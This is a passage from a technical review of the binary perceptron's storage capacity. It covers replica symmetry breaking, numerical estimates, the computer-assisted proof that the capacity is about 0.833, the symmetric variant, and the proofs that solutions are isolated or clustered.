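Setting the entropy to zero is a sensible repair, but it does not follow from the replica-symmetric calculation. Krauth and Mézard derived it by allowing errors at a price. They gave each weight vector the factor e^(−βE), where E is the number of patterns it misclassifies and β is the price of an error. The sum of these factors over all weight vectors becomes the number of solutions as β goes to infinity. Let φ(β) be the replica-symmetric value of its average logarithm, divided by N. The weight vectors that dominate the sum then have entropy

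S(β) = φ(β) − β φ′(β).

The next step drops the assumption that every pair of copies has the same overlap. In the simplest version of Giorgio Parisi's scheme, the n copies fall into groups of m. Two copies have overlap q₁ if they are in the same group and a lower overlap q₀ if they are in different groups. When n goes to zero, m lies between 0 and 1, and 1−m is the probability that two weight vectors drawn for the same training set belong to the same group.

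Krauth and Mézard searched numerically for a solution with two different overlaps, and the only consistent one they found has q₁ = 1. All copies in a group are then the same weight vector. Since m identical copies pay for each error m times, a group behaves like a single copy at price βm. There are n/m such groups, so the new expression is just the old one with a different price:

φ₁(β, m) = φ(βm)/m.

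This has to be stationary in m. Its derivative is −S(βm)/m², so the entropy must be zero at the price βm.

Below a load of 0.833, the replica-symmetric entropy stays positive however large the penalty per error, so no such m exists and the original solution remains valid. Above 0.833, the entropy reaches zero at a finite penalty. Raising the penalty further has no effect, because the sum has already frozen onto the weight vectors with the fewest errors, and those still misclassify a positive fraction of the patterns. At 0.833, the entropy reaches zero only at an infinite penalty, which is the condition φ = 0.

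Györgyi's *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* compares this freezing to that in the random energy model, a simple spin glass in which every configuration has an independent random energy. The comparison is not exact because, as Krauth and Mézard point out, the errors of different weight vectors are correlated, so the annealed average is wrong even before freezing.

A replica-symmetric solution often becomes unstable at the load where it fails, meaning that a small difference between the overlaps starts to grow. With binary weights, it fails before it becomes unstable. Krauth and Mézard found that the solution stays locally stable up to a load of 1.015, well above the load at which its entropy turns negative. Györgyi puts the instability at 4/π, but the stability condition supports the lower figure, because the quantity that must stay below one is already 0.94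 at a load of 1 and grows without limit as the load approaches 4/π. No instability marks the failure because the new overlap q₁ = 1 appears all at once instead of branching off gradually from q = 0.56.

Krauth and Mézard also tried a second step of symmetry breaking and found nothing new, though they said only that their solution "might be exact". Györgyi reports some support from a calculation by Fontanari and Meir, who fixed the number of errors instead of penalising them and got the same results without breaking replica symmetry.

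### Why the last solutions are far apart

At capacity, two binary solutions typically still differ in about 22% of their weights, whereas the solutions of a continuous perceptron converge to a single point. Krauth and Mézard explained the difference with a rough estimate. The cube has 2^N corners, so the region of continuous solutions should contain about one corner when it covers a fraction 2^(−N) of the sphere. By Gardner's formula, this happens at a load of 0.85, close to the binary capacity of 0.833. The estimate would be exact if the region's shape were completely random.

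At that load, the overlap between two continuous solutions is only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees, so the region they occupy is still wide when it no longer contains any binary solutions. A continuous perceptron still has solutions up to a load of 2, where the region shrinks to a point.

In the example with 1,000 weights, the binary solutions run out abruptly. At 800 patterns there are about 10^15 of them, nearly all isolated from one another. Around this load, each additional pattern typically eliminates about two thirds of the remaining solutions, so about 33 more patterns are enough to remove them all. Over those 33 patterns, the share of weights on which two solutions typically differ falls only from 23% to 22%.

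### Checking every weight vector

The first numerical estimates were too rough to test the prediction. Amaldi and Nicolis (1989), in *Stability-capacity diagram of a neural network with Ising bonds*, used simulated annealing and tabu search, which look for good weight vectors without examining them all, and found a capacity below one. Krauth and Mézard quote their estimate as 0.6 to 0.9. They also quote 0.75 ± 0.05, which Gardner and Derrida got from small systems.

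A heuristic search can fail even when a solution exists, so a reliable test has to rule out every weight vector. Krauth and Opper did this in 1989 by complete enumeration, a method that various groups used for networks of up to 25 neurons. Krauth and Opper compared theory and simulation at many loads by finding the largest margin a unit could achieve. At a load of 10 this margin is negative, because some patterns must fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The predicted value is −1.508, and the simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02.

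Milde and Kobe (1997), in *An exact learning algorithm for autoassociative neural networks with binary couplings*, reached 40 neurons with an exact search that skips hopeless cases. It fixes the weights one at a time and abandons a partial choice as soon as even the best completion would fall short. With 25 neurons it had to examine between 0.0001% and 8% of the possibilities. They sampled 10,000 training sets for the smallest networks but only 100 for the largest, and then extrapolated to infinite size:

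| Search | Inputs | Extrapolated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Milde and Kobe, 4 to 40 neurons | Gaussian | 0.834 |
| Milde and Kobe, 4 to 40 neurons | uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.832 |
| Milde and Kobe, even sizes only | ±1 | 0.827 |
| *Perceptron capacity revisited*, 2 to 20 weights | independent random | 0.819 |

Milde and Kobe used Krauth and Opper's approach, extrapolating the margin at fixed load, and found 0.833 for Gaussian inputs. The agreement is good, but I would not rely on the third decimal. No theory describes how capacity approaches its limit as the unit grows, so all four values in the table come from fitting a quadratic curve. For ±1 inputs, odd and even sizes behave so differently that Milde and Kobe could not fit the odd ones. The last estimate used a million training sets for each size and was still 0.014 below the prediction, so the error probably comes from the extrapolation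 rather than the sampling.

*The binary perceptron and general aspects of non-self-averaged quantities* (1993) raised the possibility, supported by simulations, that the capacity varies from one training set to another even in the limit of infinite system size. If so, there would be no single capacity to calculate. Exhaustive searches of systems as small as 40 weights can hardly rule this out.

### Margins and other sets of weights

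A positive margin κ lowers the capacity. At κ = 1, where every pattern must clear the threshold by one standard deviation, the zero-entropy condition gives a capacity of 0.27 for binary weights, about two-thirds less than with no margin. The capacity for continuous weights at the same margin is 0.52.

The counting bound also depends on the margin κ. A random weight vector satisfies one pattern with probability H(κ), so the mean number of solutions is 2^N H(κ)^P and the capacity is at most ln 2/|ln H(κ)|. This bound is 0.38 at κ = 1, well above the actual capacity of 0.27. At κ = −1.508 it is 10.2, only slightly above the predicted 10. At this margin, each pattern rules out less than 7% of all weight vectors, and the typical and mean numbers of solutions are much closer.

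In *Capacity of neural networks with discrete synaptic couplings* (1990), Gutfreund and Stein found that the same condition, zero replica-symmetric entropy, also gives the best estimate of capacity for other sets of allowed weights. They considered weights of 0 or 1, weights with more equally spaced values between −1 and 1, and the limit in which each weight can be any real number in that interval. Stojnic later determined the exact capacity for the continuous interval. At zero margin it must be 2, because any solution with unrestricted real weights can be scaled down until every weight lies in the interval, without changing its outputs.

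A counting argument also shows that if each weight has L possible values, the capacity is at most log₂ L. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* notes that this bound is useful only for small L, since discrete weights can never do better than continuous ones, whose capacity of 2 is a tighter limit once L exceeds 4.

*Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2016) calculates how capacity grows with the number of values each weight can take when weights cannot be negative. This constraint is roughly true of a biological synapse that cannot switch between excitation and inhibition. The weights are whole numbers from 0 to a maximum L, the inputs and labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the threshold is set to its best value. For L = 1 the capacity is 0.59. For L of 5 or more it is approximately 1 − 0.5/L^0.85, which approaches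 1, the known capacity for non-negative real weights, as L grows. With eight values (L = 7), the capacity is already about 0.90.

### Bits stored and bits used

A random label carries one bit of information, so capacity is also the number of bits stored per weight. Dividing it by the number of bits needed to write down a weight shows how efficiently the unit uses its memory:

| Possible weights | Bits stored per weight | Bits to write one weight | Bits stored per bit of memory |
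|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0 to 7 | about 0.90 | 3 | about 0.30 |
| any non-negative number | 1 | no fixed limit | depends on precision |
| any real number | 2 | no fixed limit | depends on precision |

A continuous perceptron stores 2.4 times as much per weight as a binary one. But if each continuous weight takes 32 bits, which Baldassi and colleagues give as the usual minimum precision in machine learning, the continuous perceptron stores only about 0.06 bits per bit of memory, about 13 times less than the binary one.

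These figures are for the best possible weights, which simple learning rules do not find. Krauth and Mézard cite a capacity of about 0.1 for the clipped Hebb rule, which sums the products of input and label over all patterns and keeps only the sign of each sum.

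## Has the capacity of 0.833 been proved?

Yes, it has been proved for binary weights and zero margin. In July 2026 Yitzchak Shmalo finished a computer-assisted proof that the largest number of random patterns a binary perceptron can store, divided by N, converges in probability to the constant that Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989. The constant lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The proof combines a lower bound from Ding and Sun with an upper bound from Brice Huang. Each bound had depended on an unproved inequality that looked true on a plot. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, credit the result to all three works.

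### Why two averages are not enough

Probabilists often locate a threshold like this from the mean of Z and the mean of Z², where Z is the number of solutions. The mean of Z gives an upper bound on the capacity, which for the binary perceptron is only the counting bound of 1. To show that solutions do exist, one can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

P(Z > 0) ≥ ⟨Z⟩² / ⟨Z²⟩,

which is useful as long as ⟨Z²⟩ is not much larger than ⟨Z⟩².

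To find ⟨Z²⟩, one counts the pairs of weight vectors that both solve the training set. Two vectors with overlap q both classify a random pattern correctly with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π). This is Φ(q) = 1 + (2/π) arcsin q times the probability for two vectors with overlap zero. Pairs with overlap q therefore contribute about e^(N F(q)) to the ratio ⟨Z²⟩/⟨Z⟩², where

F(q) = α ln Φ(q) − ½ [(1+q) ln(1+q) + (1−q) ln(1−q)].

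The subtracted term accounts for the scarcity of pairs whose overlap is far from zero. The method works only if F is negative everywhere except at q = 0, where it is zero. But F has slope 2α/π there, so it is positive for small positive q at any load. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, the inequality shows only that a solution exists with probability at least about 10^(−19), although the load is far below capacity and a solution almost certainly exists.

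Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, traces both failures to the centre of mass of the solutions. This centre is the average of all the solutions to one training set, a vector of length √(qN), where q is the typical overlap between two solutions. At capacity q is 0.564, so the centre lies about three quarters of the way from the origin to the sphere on which the solutions lie. Its direction varies randomly from one training set to another. Rare training sets that put the centre in an unusual position have so many extra solutions that they dominate both averages, which makes the mean number of solutions much larger than the typical number.

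### A constraint that keeps the centre at zero

In a variant called the symmetric binary perceptron, the weighted sum has to stay close to zero instead of falling on the correct side of it. The weights are still ±1, and each pattern requires

|w·ξ|/√N ≤ κ.

The labels have no effect. If w is a solution then −w is too, so the centre of mass of the solutions is exactly at the origin.

The counting bound takes the same form as for the ordinary perceptron, except that a weight vector now satisfies a pattern with probability p = P(|X| ≤ κ), where X is a standard normal variable. The mean number of solutions falls to one at the load

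α_c(κ) = ln 2 / (−ln p).

Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, showed that this is the true capacity for every κ, given two assumptions they considered natural. For κ = 1, p is 0.683 and the capacity is 1.816. The symmetric perceptron is most comparable to the ordinary one at κ = 0.674, where p is 1/2 and each pattern rules out half of all weight vectors, as an ordinary pattern does at zero margin. Its capacity is then exactly 1, the upper limit from the counting argument, whereas the ordinary perceptron's is only 0.833.

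The function F shows why the moment methods work here. At a load of 0.5 it takes these values:

| Overlap q | F, ordinary perceptron | F, symmetric perceptron with κ = 0.674 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.334 | −0.080 |
| −0.25 | −0.119 | −0.020 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.043 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | +0.013 | −0.080 |
| 1 | −0.347 | −0.347 |

Reversing the sign of one vector in a pair does not affect whether it is a solution, so F is symmetric in q and has zero slope at q = 0. At q = 1 the two vectors are identical, and F equals −α ln p − ln 2, which rises to zero at α_c. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free energy fluctuations of symmetric perceptron models up to and including criticality* that F is negative at every nonzero overlap when α is below α_c.

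The inequality for P(Z > 0) guarantees a solution only with some fixed positive probability. Two papers from 2021 removed the remaining gaps, one by Perkins and Changji Xu and the other, *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, by Abbe, Li and Sly. *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs* (2023) describes another method. If a solution exists with positive probability for some κ, then one almost certainly exists for a very slightly larger κ. Since α_c varies continuously with κ, the increase does not change the capacity in the limit.

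Abbe, Li and Sly also found that, below capacity, the logarithm of the number of solutions has a normal distribution whose spread does not grow with N. For κ = 1 and a load of 1, Du and colleagues' version of the formula puts the typical number of solutions at 0.84 times the mean, give or take a factor of about 1.8. With 1,000 weights the mean is about 10^135, so a factor of 1.8 makes little difference.

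Aubin and colleagues also studied the opposite constraint, in which the weighted sum must be at least κ√N in absolute value. Its solutions also come in pairs w and −w, but the formula from the mean gives the capacity only for κ up to about 0.817. Above that value, F develops a minimum at zero overlap before the mean number of solutions reaches one, and they concluded that calculating the exact capacity would require infinitely many steps of replica symmetry breaking.

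### Early bounds for the ordinary perceptron

Each pattern rules out half of the cube of weight vectors, so the capacity problem can also be stated as how many random half-cubes it takes to cover the cube. Using this formulation, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche showed in 1998 that, for some positive ε, the number of patterns stored per weight is between ε and 1−ε with probability tending to one. Michel Talagrand proved a similar result in 1999. The number of patterns that can be stored is therefore proportional to the number of weights, and the counting bound is not tight. Altschuler and Tikhomirov lowered the upper bound to 0.847 in 2024, without relying on any unproved inequality.

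Talagrand proved that the replica-symmetric formula gives the correct entropy when the load is small enough. Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues gave a different proof for a broader class of constraints in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*. These results confirm the formula where solutions are plentiful, but they do not cover the loads at which solutions run out.

### A lower bound from an approximate centre

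If the centre of the solutions were known, one could measure every weight vector relative to it, and the moment methods might work as they do for the symmetric perceptron. But the centre depends on the training set in a complicated way, so Ding and Sun replaced it with an approximation, which they computed with a simple algorithm called approximate message passing.

The algorithm keeps one number m_i for each weight, an estimate of that weight's average over all solutions, and one number n_a for each pattern. It starts with every m_i equal to √q and every n_a equal to zero, then repeats two steps:

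1. For each pattern, compute the stability that the current m would give it, subtract (1−q) times the previous n_a, and convert the result into a new n_a. The new value is large if the pattern is violated or nearly violated, and close to zero if the pattern is comfortably satisfied.
2. For each weight, add up the corresponding inputs of all patterns, each multiplied by its n_a and divided by √N. Subtract a multiple of the previous m_i and take the hyperbolic tangent to get the new m_i.

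The subtractions stop an estimate from feeding back on itself through the patterns. Earlier theorems by Bayati and Montanari and by Bolthausen give the exact distribution of the estimates after any fixed number of steps, when N is large. Each m_i is distributed like tanh(√q̂ x), where x is a standard normal variable. The replica calculation gives the same form for the average of one weight. After many steps, the estimates hardly change from one step to the next.

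Ding and Sun then calculated the mean of Z and of Z² with the outcome of these steps held fixed. They counted only the solutions that have prescribed inner products with the successive estimates of the centre. This restriction can only lower the count, so a positive count still proves that solutions exist. The logarithm of the mean count is then N times the replica-symmetric entropy, to leading order, and a single variable λ governs the mean square. λ measures how much two solutions overlap beyond their shared centre, with λ = 0 for no further overlap and λ = 1 for identical solutions.

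A solution exists with positive probability at every load below 0.833 if an explicit function of λ is negative everywhere except at 0 and 1. This function plays the same role as F did before, and if it is negative, no other kind of pair dominates. In 2018, Ding and Sun had checked this condition only with ordinary numerical integration, whose rounding and approximation errors have no guaranteed limit.

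### From a positive probability to near certainty

"Positive probability" could mean 1%, so the result might not hold for typical training sets. Changji Xu (2021) proved a sharp-threshold theorem that closes this gap for ±1 inputs, and Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun (2023) extended it to other inputs. The theorem gives a threshold load α_N for each N. As N grows, the probability that a solution exists tends to one at loads a fixed amount below α_N and to zero at loads a fixed amount above it. The probability therefore cannot stay near 1%, or any other value strictly between zero and one, over a range of loads. If it stays above some positive constant at each load below 0.833, then α_N cannot remain a fixed amount below 0.833, and the probability at those loads must tend to one.

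The theorem rules out the 1993 suggestion that the capacity might vary between training sets of the same size even in the limit of large N. It does not give the value of α_N or show that α_N converges as N grows, which would require matching upper and lower bounds.

Nakajima and Sun also proved that α_N is the same, up to a difference that vanishes for large N, for a broad class of inputs. The input components must be independent, with mean zero, variance one and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Gaussian and ±1 inputs both qualify, so Ding and Sun's capacity result for Gaussian inputs also applies to the ±1 inputs that Krauth and Mézard studied. Uniform inputs qualify after rescaling, which does not change the capacity at zero margin. The small differences between the capacities that Milde and Kobe measured for these three kinds of input must therefore come from small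 sizes, sampling and extrapolation. The theorem does not cover random orthogonal inputs, because their components are not independent.

### An upper bound from a planted centre

Ding and Sun only had to show that some solution exists, so they could leave out weight vectors that complicated the calculation, but a proof of an upper bound has to rule out every weight vector. When all of them are included, calculating the mean number of solutions becomes an optimisation problem whose number of variables grows with the number of steps of the algorithm, and Huang saw no practical way to solve it.

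Huang avoided the individual steps by conditioning on the point the algorithm converges to, where the estimates m and n satisfy both update rules exactly. For fixed m and n, these rules are linear equations in the inputs. Gaussian inputs remain Gaussian when conditioned on linear equations, so one can calculate the mean number of solutions with only two variables.

This amounts to choosing the centre first and then drawing a training set that has it, which is called a planted model. The teacher-student problem is similar but plants a solution instead of a centre. A planted training set is distributed differently from an ordinary one, so Huang had to show that events that are very unlikely in the planted model are also very unlikely in the original. More precisely, the probability of any event in the original model is at most a constant times the square root of its largest probability in the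 planted model, plus an exponentially small term.

The comparison would fail if a typical training set had many possible centres, since planting would then make training sets with more centres more likely. Huang ruled this out with a counting argument. A training set with three possible centres can arise in the planted model in three ways, one for each centre. The algorithm's only input is the training set, so it returns the same answer each time and finds the planted centre in at most one of the three cases. Yet Huang proved that it finds the planted centre with probability exponentially close to one. Training sets with several centres must therefore be very rare. For technical reasons, the proof uses slightly perturbed versions of the equations and covers only centres with the predicted distribution of coordinates.

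At a load of 0.833, the mean number of solutions in the planted model grows more slowly than any exponential in N. Each further pattern halves the mean, and raising the load by any fixed amount adds a number of patterns proportional to N, so the mean then shrinks exponentially with N. The original model almost certainly has no solution at this higher load either.

Calculating this mean required a separate inequality. Huang sorted the weight vectors into classes by their correlation with the centre, using two parameters λ₁ and λ₂. An explicit function of these parameters bounds the logarithm of the mean number of solutions in each class, divided by N. The function is zero at (1, 0), the class that averages to the centre itself, and the proof requires that it is not positive anywhere else. Huang showed that (1, 0) is a local maximum, and a plot suggested that the function is lower everywhere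 else.

### How a computer proved both inequalities

A plot can miss a narrow peak between two of its points. Shmalo replaced plotting with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds outwards. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, for example, then x² lies between 0.16 and 0.25. If the computed range of a function over a small cell lies below zero, the function is negative at every point of that cell. Covering a region with finitely many such cells proves that the function is negative throughout the region.

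Huang's two parameters range over an infinite plane, which finitely many small cells cannot cover. Shmalo changed to coordinates that describe how a class of weight vectors correlates with the centre. These coordinates fill a bounded convex region, and about 3,300 cells were enough to prove the inequality on most of it.

Checking signs cannot work close to the maximum, where the true value is zero and any range around it includes positive numbers. Shmalo instead followed straight lines outwards from the maximum and certified that an upper bound on the function curves downwards along each one. Because the bound starts at zero with zero slope and curves downwards, it cannot become positive. This part of the proof used more than 16,000 pieces.

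Ding and Sun's function needed similar care at λ = 0 because its value and slope are both zero there. Shmalo certified the function's sign directly on some intervals, the sign of its slope on others, and its downward curvature around zero. A separate argument covered values of λ close to 1. The computation also confirmed the narrow interval in which Ding and Sun had placed the capacity.

With both inequalities established, Ding and Sun's lower bound, the sharp-threshold theorem and Huang's upper bound together prove that the capacity is about 0.833. The result holds for Gaussian inputs, ±1 inputs and every other distribution that Nakajima and Sun's theorem covers.

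Interval arithmetic protects against rounding errors but not against mistakes in the formulas. Independent calculations exposed two such mistakes: an integration rule that produced overly narrow ranges and a wrong sign in a second derivative. Shmalo corrected both before the final runs and published the programs and certificates. Ordinary proofs on paper connect the numerical checks to the theorem. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work in long unattended sessions. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs and reviewed the mathematics.

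### What is still conditional at other margins

The proof covers only κ = 0. The prediction of 0.27 for κ = 1, for instance, still has no complete proof. Huang's upper bound applies to any margin if four conditions hold there:

- The two replica-symmetric equations have a unique solution in a suitable range, and its entropy falls through zero once as the load increases.
- The message-passing algorithm converges.
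- The function whose stationary point defines the centre has the right curvature near that point.
- The inequality in λ₁ and λ₂ holds.

All of these depend on the margin κ, and the certified computations are for κ = 0. Ding and Sun wrote most of their lower-bound argument for general κ, but a few steps use κ = 0.

*Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) settles part of the first condition by proving that, for every margin κ ≥ 0, the replica-symmetric equations have exactly one solution at loads up to an explicit value. This makes the prediction better defined at those margins but does not show that it is the true capacity.

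A more general result came from OpenAI in September 2026. As Chen and Mourrat report, it gives a formula for the limiting free energy of the binary perceptron at every load and temperature. Up to sign, the free energy is the average logarithm that Krauth and Mézard calculated with a penalty for each error, and a high temperature means a small penalty. The formula allows for any amount of replica symmetry breaking. It uses one function to describe the overlaps and another for the corresponding couplings, maximising over the couplings and then minimising over the overlaps. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) arrives at the same expression differently and shows that it reduces to Gardner's formula if all pairs of copies have the same overlap. Obtaining Krauth and Mézard's capacity at another margin this way would still require finding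 the optimum and showing that its entropy reaches zero at the predicted load.

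## How are the solutions arranged in weight space?

Nearly every solution of a large binary perceptron is isolated, meaning that at least a fixed fraction of the N weights must be flipped to reach any other solution. This holds at every positive load, even where there are exponentially many solutions. Krauth and Mézard's solution with q₁ = 1 had suggested this, because it implies that each group of solutions is too small to contribute to the entropy. In 2013 and 2014, Haiping Huang and colleagues made the stronger prediction that a typical solution is alone in its group, which is called strong freezing. Gong and Li proved this in October 2026.

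### Counting solutions at a given distance

Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013), in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem*, counted pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction d of their weights. (Brice Huang, who proved the upper bound on capacity, is a different person.) The annealed version is the same count of pairs that gives the mean of Z², now written in terms of d. About e^(N h(d)) vectors lie at distance d from a given one, where h(d) = −d ln d − (1−d) ln(1−d). If θ is the angle between the two vectors of a pair, so that cos θ = 1−2d, the logarithm of the mean number of pairs, divided by N, is

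s(d) = (1−α) ln 2 + h(d) + α ln(1 − θ/π).

The first term is the annealed entropy of single solutions, so the other two determine the number of partners per solution. When d is small, h(d) is about d ln(1/d) and the last term is about −(2α/π)√d. For small enough d, the square-root term is larger in magnitude, so pairs at that distance are exponentially rarer than solutions, and most solutions have no partner there. This holds up to a distance of 0.2% of the weights at a load of 0.5, and up to 0.8% at a load of 0.8.

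The annealed formula becomes inaccurate as the load rises, so Huang and colleagues also did the replica-symmetric calculation, which agreed with estimates from a message-passing algorithm on random training sets with 501 weights. The curve s(d) again starts with an infinitely steep drop at every positive load.

Counting pairs gives extra weight to solutions with many neighbours. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (Huang and Kabashima, 2014) avoids this by picking one solution uniformly at random and averaging the logarithm of the number of solutions at distance d from it. Physicists call this average the Franz–Parisi potential. Calculating it requires two sets of replicas, one for the chosen solution and one for the vectors around it, with both numbers of replicas taken to zero. Close to the chosen solution, the same two terms compete, √d against d ln(1/d),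 which gives a minimum distance below which there are no other solutions. This distance grows with the load. Both calculations assume replica symmetry, so they are strong evidence but not proof.

### Why even one flip usually fails

The square root comes from patterns that a solution only just classifies correctly. If the inputs are ±1 and N is odd, the label times the weighted sum is an odd number, and for a solution it is positive on every pattern. Flipping one weight changes this number by 2, so only patterns where it equals 1 can become misclassified. A random flip misclassifies each of those with probability of about one half.

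The number of such patterns is proportional to √N, because there are αN patterns and their sums spread over a range of about √N. With 10,001 weights and a load of 0.5, the replica-symmetric formulas give about 100 of them. If there are exactly 100, a given flip leads to another solution with probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), and there are only 10,001 single-weight flips. In general, the probability is e^(−c√N) for some constant c.

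Flipping more weights at once doesn't produce another solution until their number is proportional to N. Flipping k weights changes each sum by about √k, which could change the classification of about √(kN) patterns. The probability that all of these patterns stay correctly classified is about e^(−c√(kN)), while there are only about e^(k ln(N/k)) ways to choose the k weights.

In small units, however, a typical solution can have dozens of other solutions one weight flip away. With 1,001 weights and 100 patterns, only about five patterns are close enough to the threshold for one flip to misclassify them, so roughly one flip in 30 leaves every pattern correctly classified. Huang and colleagues suggested that this is why some local searches succeed when N and the load are small.

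Most random constraint problems do not freeze in this way. In random k-SAT, for instance, each condition involves only k of the N true-or-false variables, whereas every pattern in a perceptron involves every weight. A fixed share of the k-SAT variables appear in no condition and can take either value, so every group of solutions is exponentially large.

### The proof of strong freezing

Gong and Li's theorem holds for every positive load and every margin. For large N, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN weight flips. The positive constants c and δ depend on the load, the margin and the distribution of the inputs. The inputs need only be independent, with mean zero and variance one.

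Mathematicians had already proved this for the symmetric perceptron, where the weighted sum must stay close to zero. They used a planted model, but planted a solution instead of a centre. The planted solution is fairly easy to prove isolated, by calculating the mean number of other solutions near it. However, planting makes a training set more likely in proportion to its number of solutions Z, so the result applies to ordinary training sets only if Z is rarely much smaller than its mean. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, added the patterns one at a time and showed that ln Z stays within order ln N of the logarithm of the mean, under an assumption about the critical points of an explicit function. Abbe, Li and Sly instead used their result on the distribution of ln Z. Neither method works for the ordinary perceptron, because its typical Z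 is exponentially smaller than the mean.

Gong and Li found a way to avoid controlling Z at all. The mean share of solutions that have another solution within r flips is at most

Σ over w and w′ of ⟨1[w and w′ are both solutions]/Z⟩,

where w′ runs over the vectors that differ from w in 1 to r weights, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor 1/Z makes this hard to calculate, since Z depends on all the patterns.

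The main step is to replace the fixed number of patterns P with a Poisson random number with mean P. Each pattern allows some set of weight vectors and excludes the rest. Because the total number of patterns is Poisson, the numbers of patterns with different allowed sets are independent. Conditioning on w being a solution therefore means that no pattern excludes w, but it doesn't change the distribution of the number of patterns for each allowed set that contains w.

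Every additional pattern of those kinds can only remove solutions. It can eliminate w′, and it can make 1/Z larger. The FKG inequality, named after Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre, applies when one quantity can only fall and another can only rise as independent variables increase. The mean of their product is then at most the product of their means. This gives

⟨1[w and w′ are both solutions]/Z⟩ ≤ e^(−Pa) ⟨1[w is a solution]/Z⟩,

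where a is the probability that a random pattern allows w but excludes w′. If one adds up 1[w is a solution]/Z over all w, the total is 1 whenever a solution exists, so Z disappears from the bound. Gong and Li then combine this inequality with the one that has w and w′ exchanged. Returning to exactly P patterns costs a factor of 3√P, because a Poisson variable equals its mean P with probability at least 1/(3√P). The mean share of solutions that are not isolated is therefore at most

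3√P Σ from k=1 to r of (N choose k) e^(−PΔ_k/2),

where Δ_k is the largest value that is guaranteed for the probability that a random pattern allows exactly one of two vectors differing in k weights. For Gaussian inputs and zero margin, this probability is simply θ/π, the rate at which two perceptrons disagree, or about (2/π)√(k/N). Gong and Li show that it is at least a constant times √(k/N) in all the other cases too.

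For a million weights at a load of 0.5, the upper bound on the share of solutions with another solution within 250 flips is about 10^(−60), and nearly all of it comes from pairs of solutions one flip apart. For 10,000 weights at the same load, the bound is useless because it exceeds one, but the solutions may well still be isolated.

### Dense regions among the isolated solutions

Algorithms find solutions at positive loads, although Huang and Kabashima concluded from the isolation of typical solutions that finding one takes exponential time. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that a broad class of reliable algorithms almost never returns isolated solutions, so non-isolated solutions must also exist.

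Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, studied the neighbourhoods of solutions found by simple learning rules. Starting from these solutions, they ran a random walk that flipped one weight at a time and moved only to other solutions. The walk could travel a distance proportional to N, and the estimated number of solutions at such distances grew exponentially with N. A separate belief propagation estimate, with 10,001 weights at a load of 0.4, also gave far more nearby solutions than a typical solution should have.

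To find such regions theoretically, Baldassi and colleagues defined the local entropy of a reference solution w as

(1/N) ln 𝒩(w, d),

where 𝒩(w, d) is the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights. Choosing w uniformly at random leads back to the Franz–Parisi potential, since isolated solutions dominate. They therefore gave each reference solution the weight 𝒩(w, d)^y. A larger y favours solutions with more neighbours, at the cost of leaving fewer reference solutions to choose from. They raised y until the entropy of the reference solutions reached zero, the highest value at which the replica-symmetric formula still made sense.

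At every load below capacity, the calculation gave a positive local entropy at small distances, and the curve was close to h(d), its value when there are no patterns and every weight vector is a solution. Baldassi and colleagues concluded that the regions are extremely dense at their core. However, both curves represent exponents, so even a small difference between them means that an exponentially small share of the nearby vectors are solutions. The dense regions shrink as the load rises and vanish at capacity. In the teacher-student problem, solutions from these regions also generalise better than typical ones.

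Gong and Li's proof confirms that such regions are rare. Solutions with exponentially many others within δN flips make up an exponentially small fraction of the total, which helps to explain why the usual entropy calculation does not detect them. But they can sometimes be detected without specially weighting the solutions. For the symmetric perceptron, *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) found exponentially large clusters within the standard one-step replica calculation, where earlier work had missed them.

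### How a connected cluster can exist

A solution can have close neighbours if few patterns are nearly violated. If the required margin is κ but some weight vector achieves a larger margin κ′, then with ±1 inputs, flipping any set of up to (κ′−κ)√N/2 of its weights gives another solution, because each flip, like reversing an input, lowers a pattern's margin by at most 2/√N.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that these neighbourhoods extend much further. They define a cluster as a set of solutions connected by flipping one weight at a time, and its diameter as the largest number of weights in which two members differ. Almost all solutions with the larger margin κ′ lie in clusters whose diameter is at least some fixed fraction of N. Nearly all of these solutions are isolated from one another by Gong and Li's theorem, so each cluster must be connected through solutions with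 margins between κ and κ′.

In the symmetric perceptron, the sum must stay within a bound instead of exceeding a margin, so solutions that satisfy a tighter bound have room to move. The argument then proves that clusters with a diameter proportional to N exist at every load below capacity. For the ordinary perceptron, Abbe and colleagues had to assume that each margin has a sharp capacity and that this capacity varies continuously with the margin.

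At low loads they proved a stronger result without that assumption. For any ε > 0 and any margin, if the load is small enough, an ordinary perceptron almost certainly has a cluster with a diameter of at least (1−ε)N. In the symmetric case the diameter is N, so the cluster contains a weight vector and its exact opposite.

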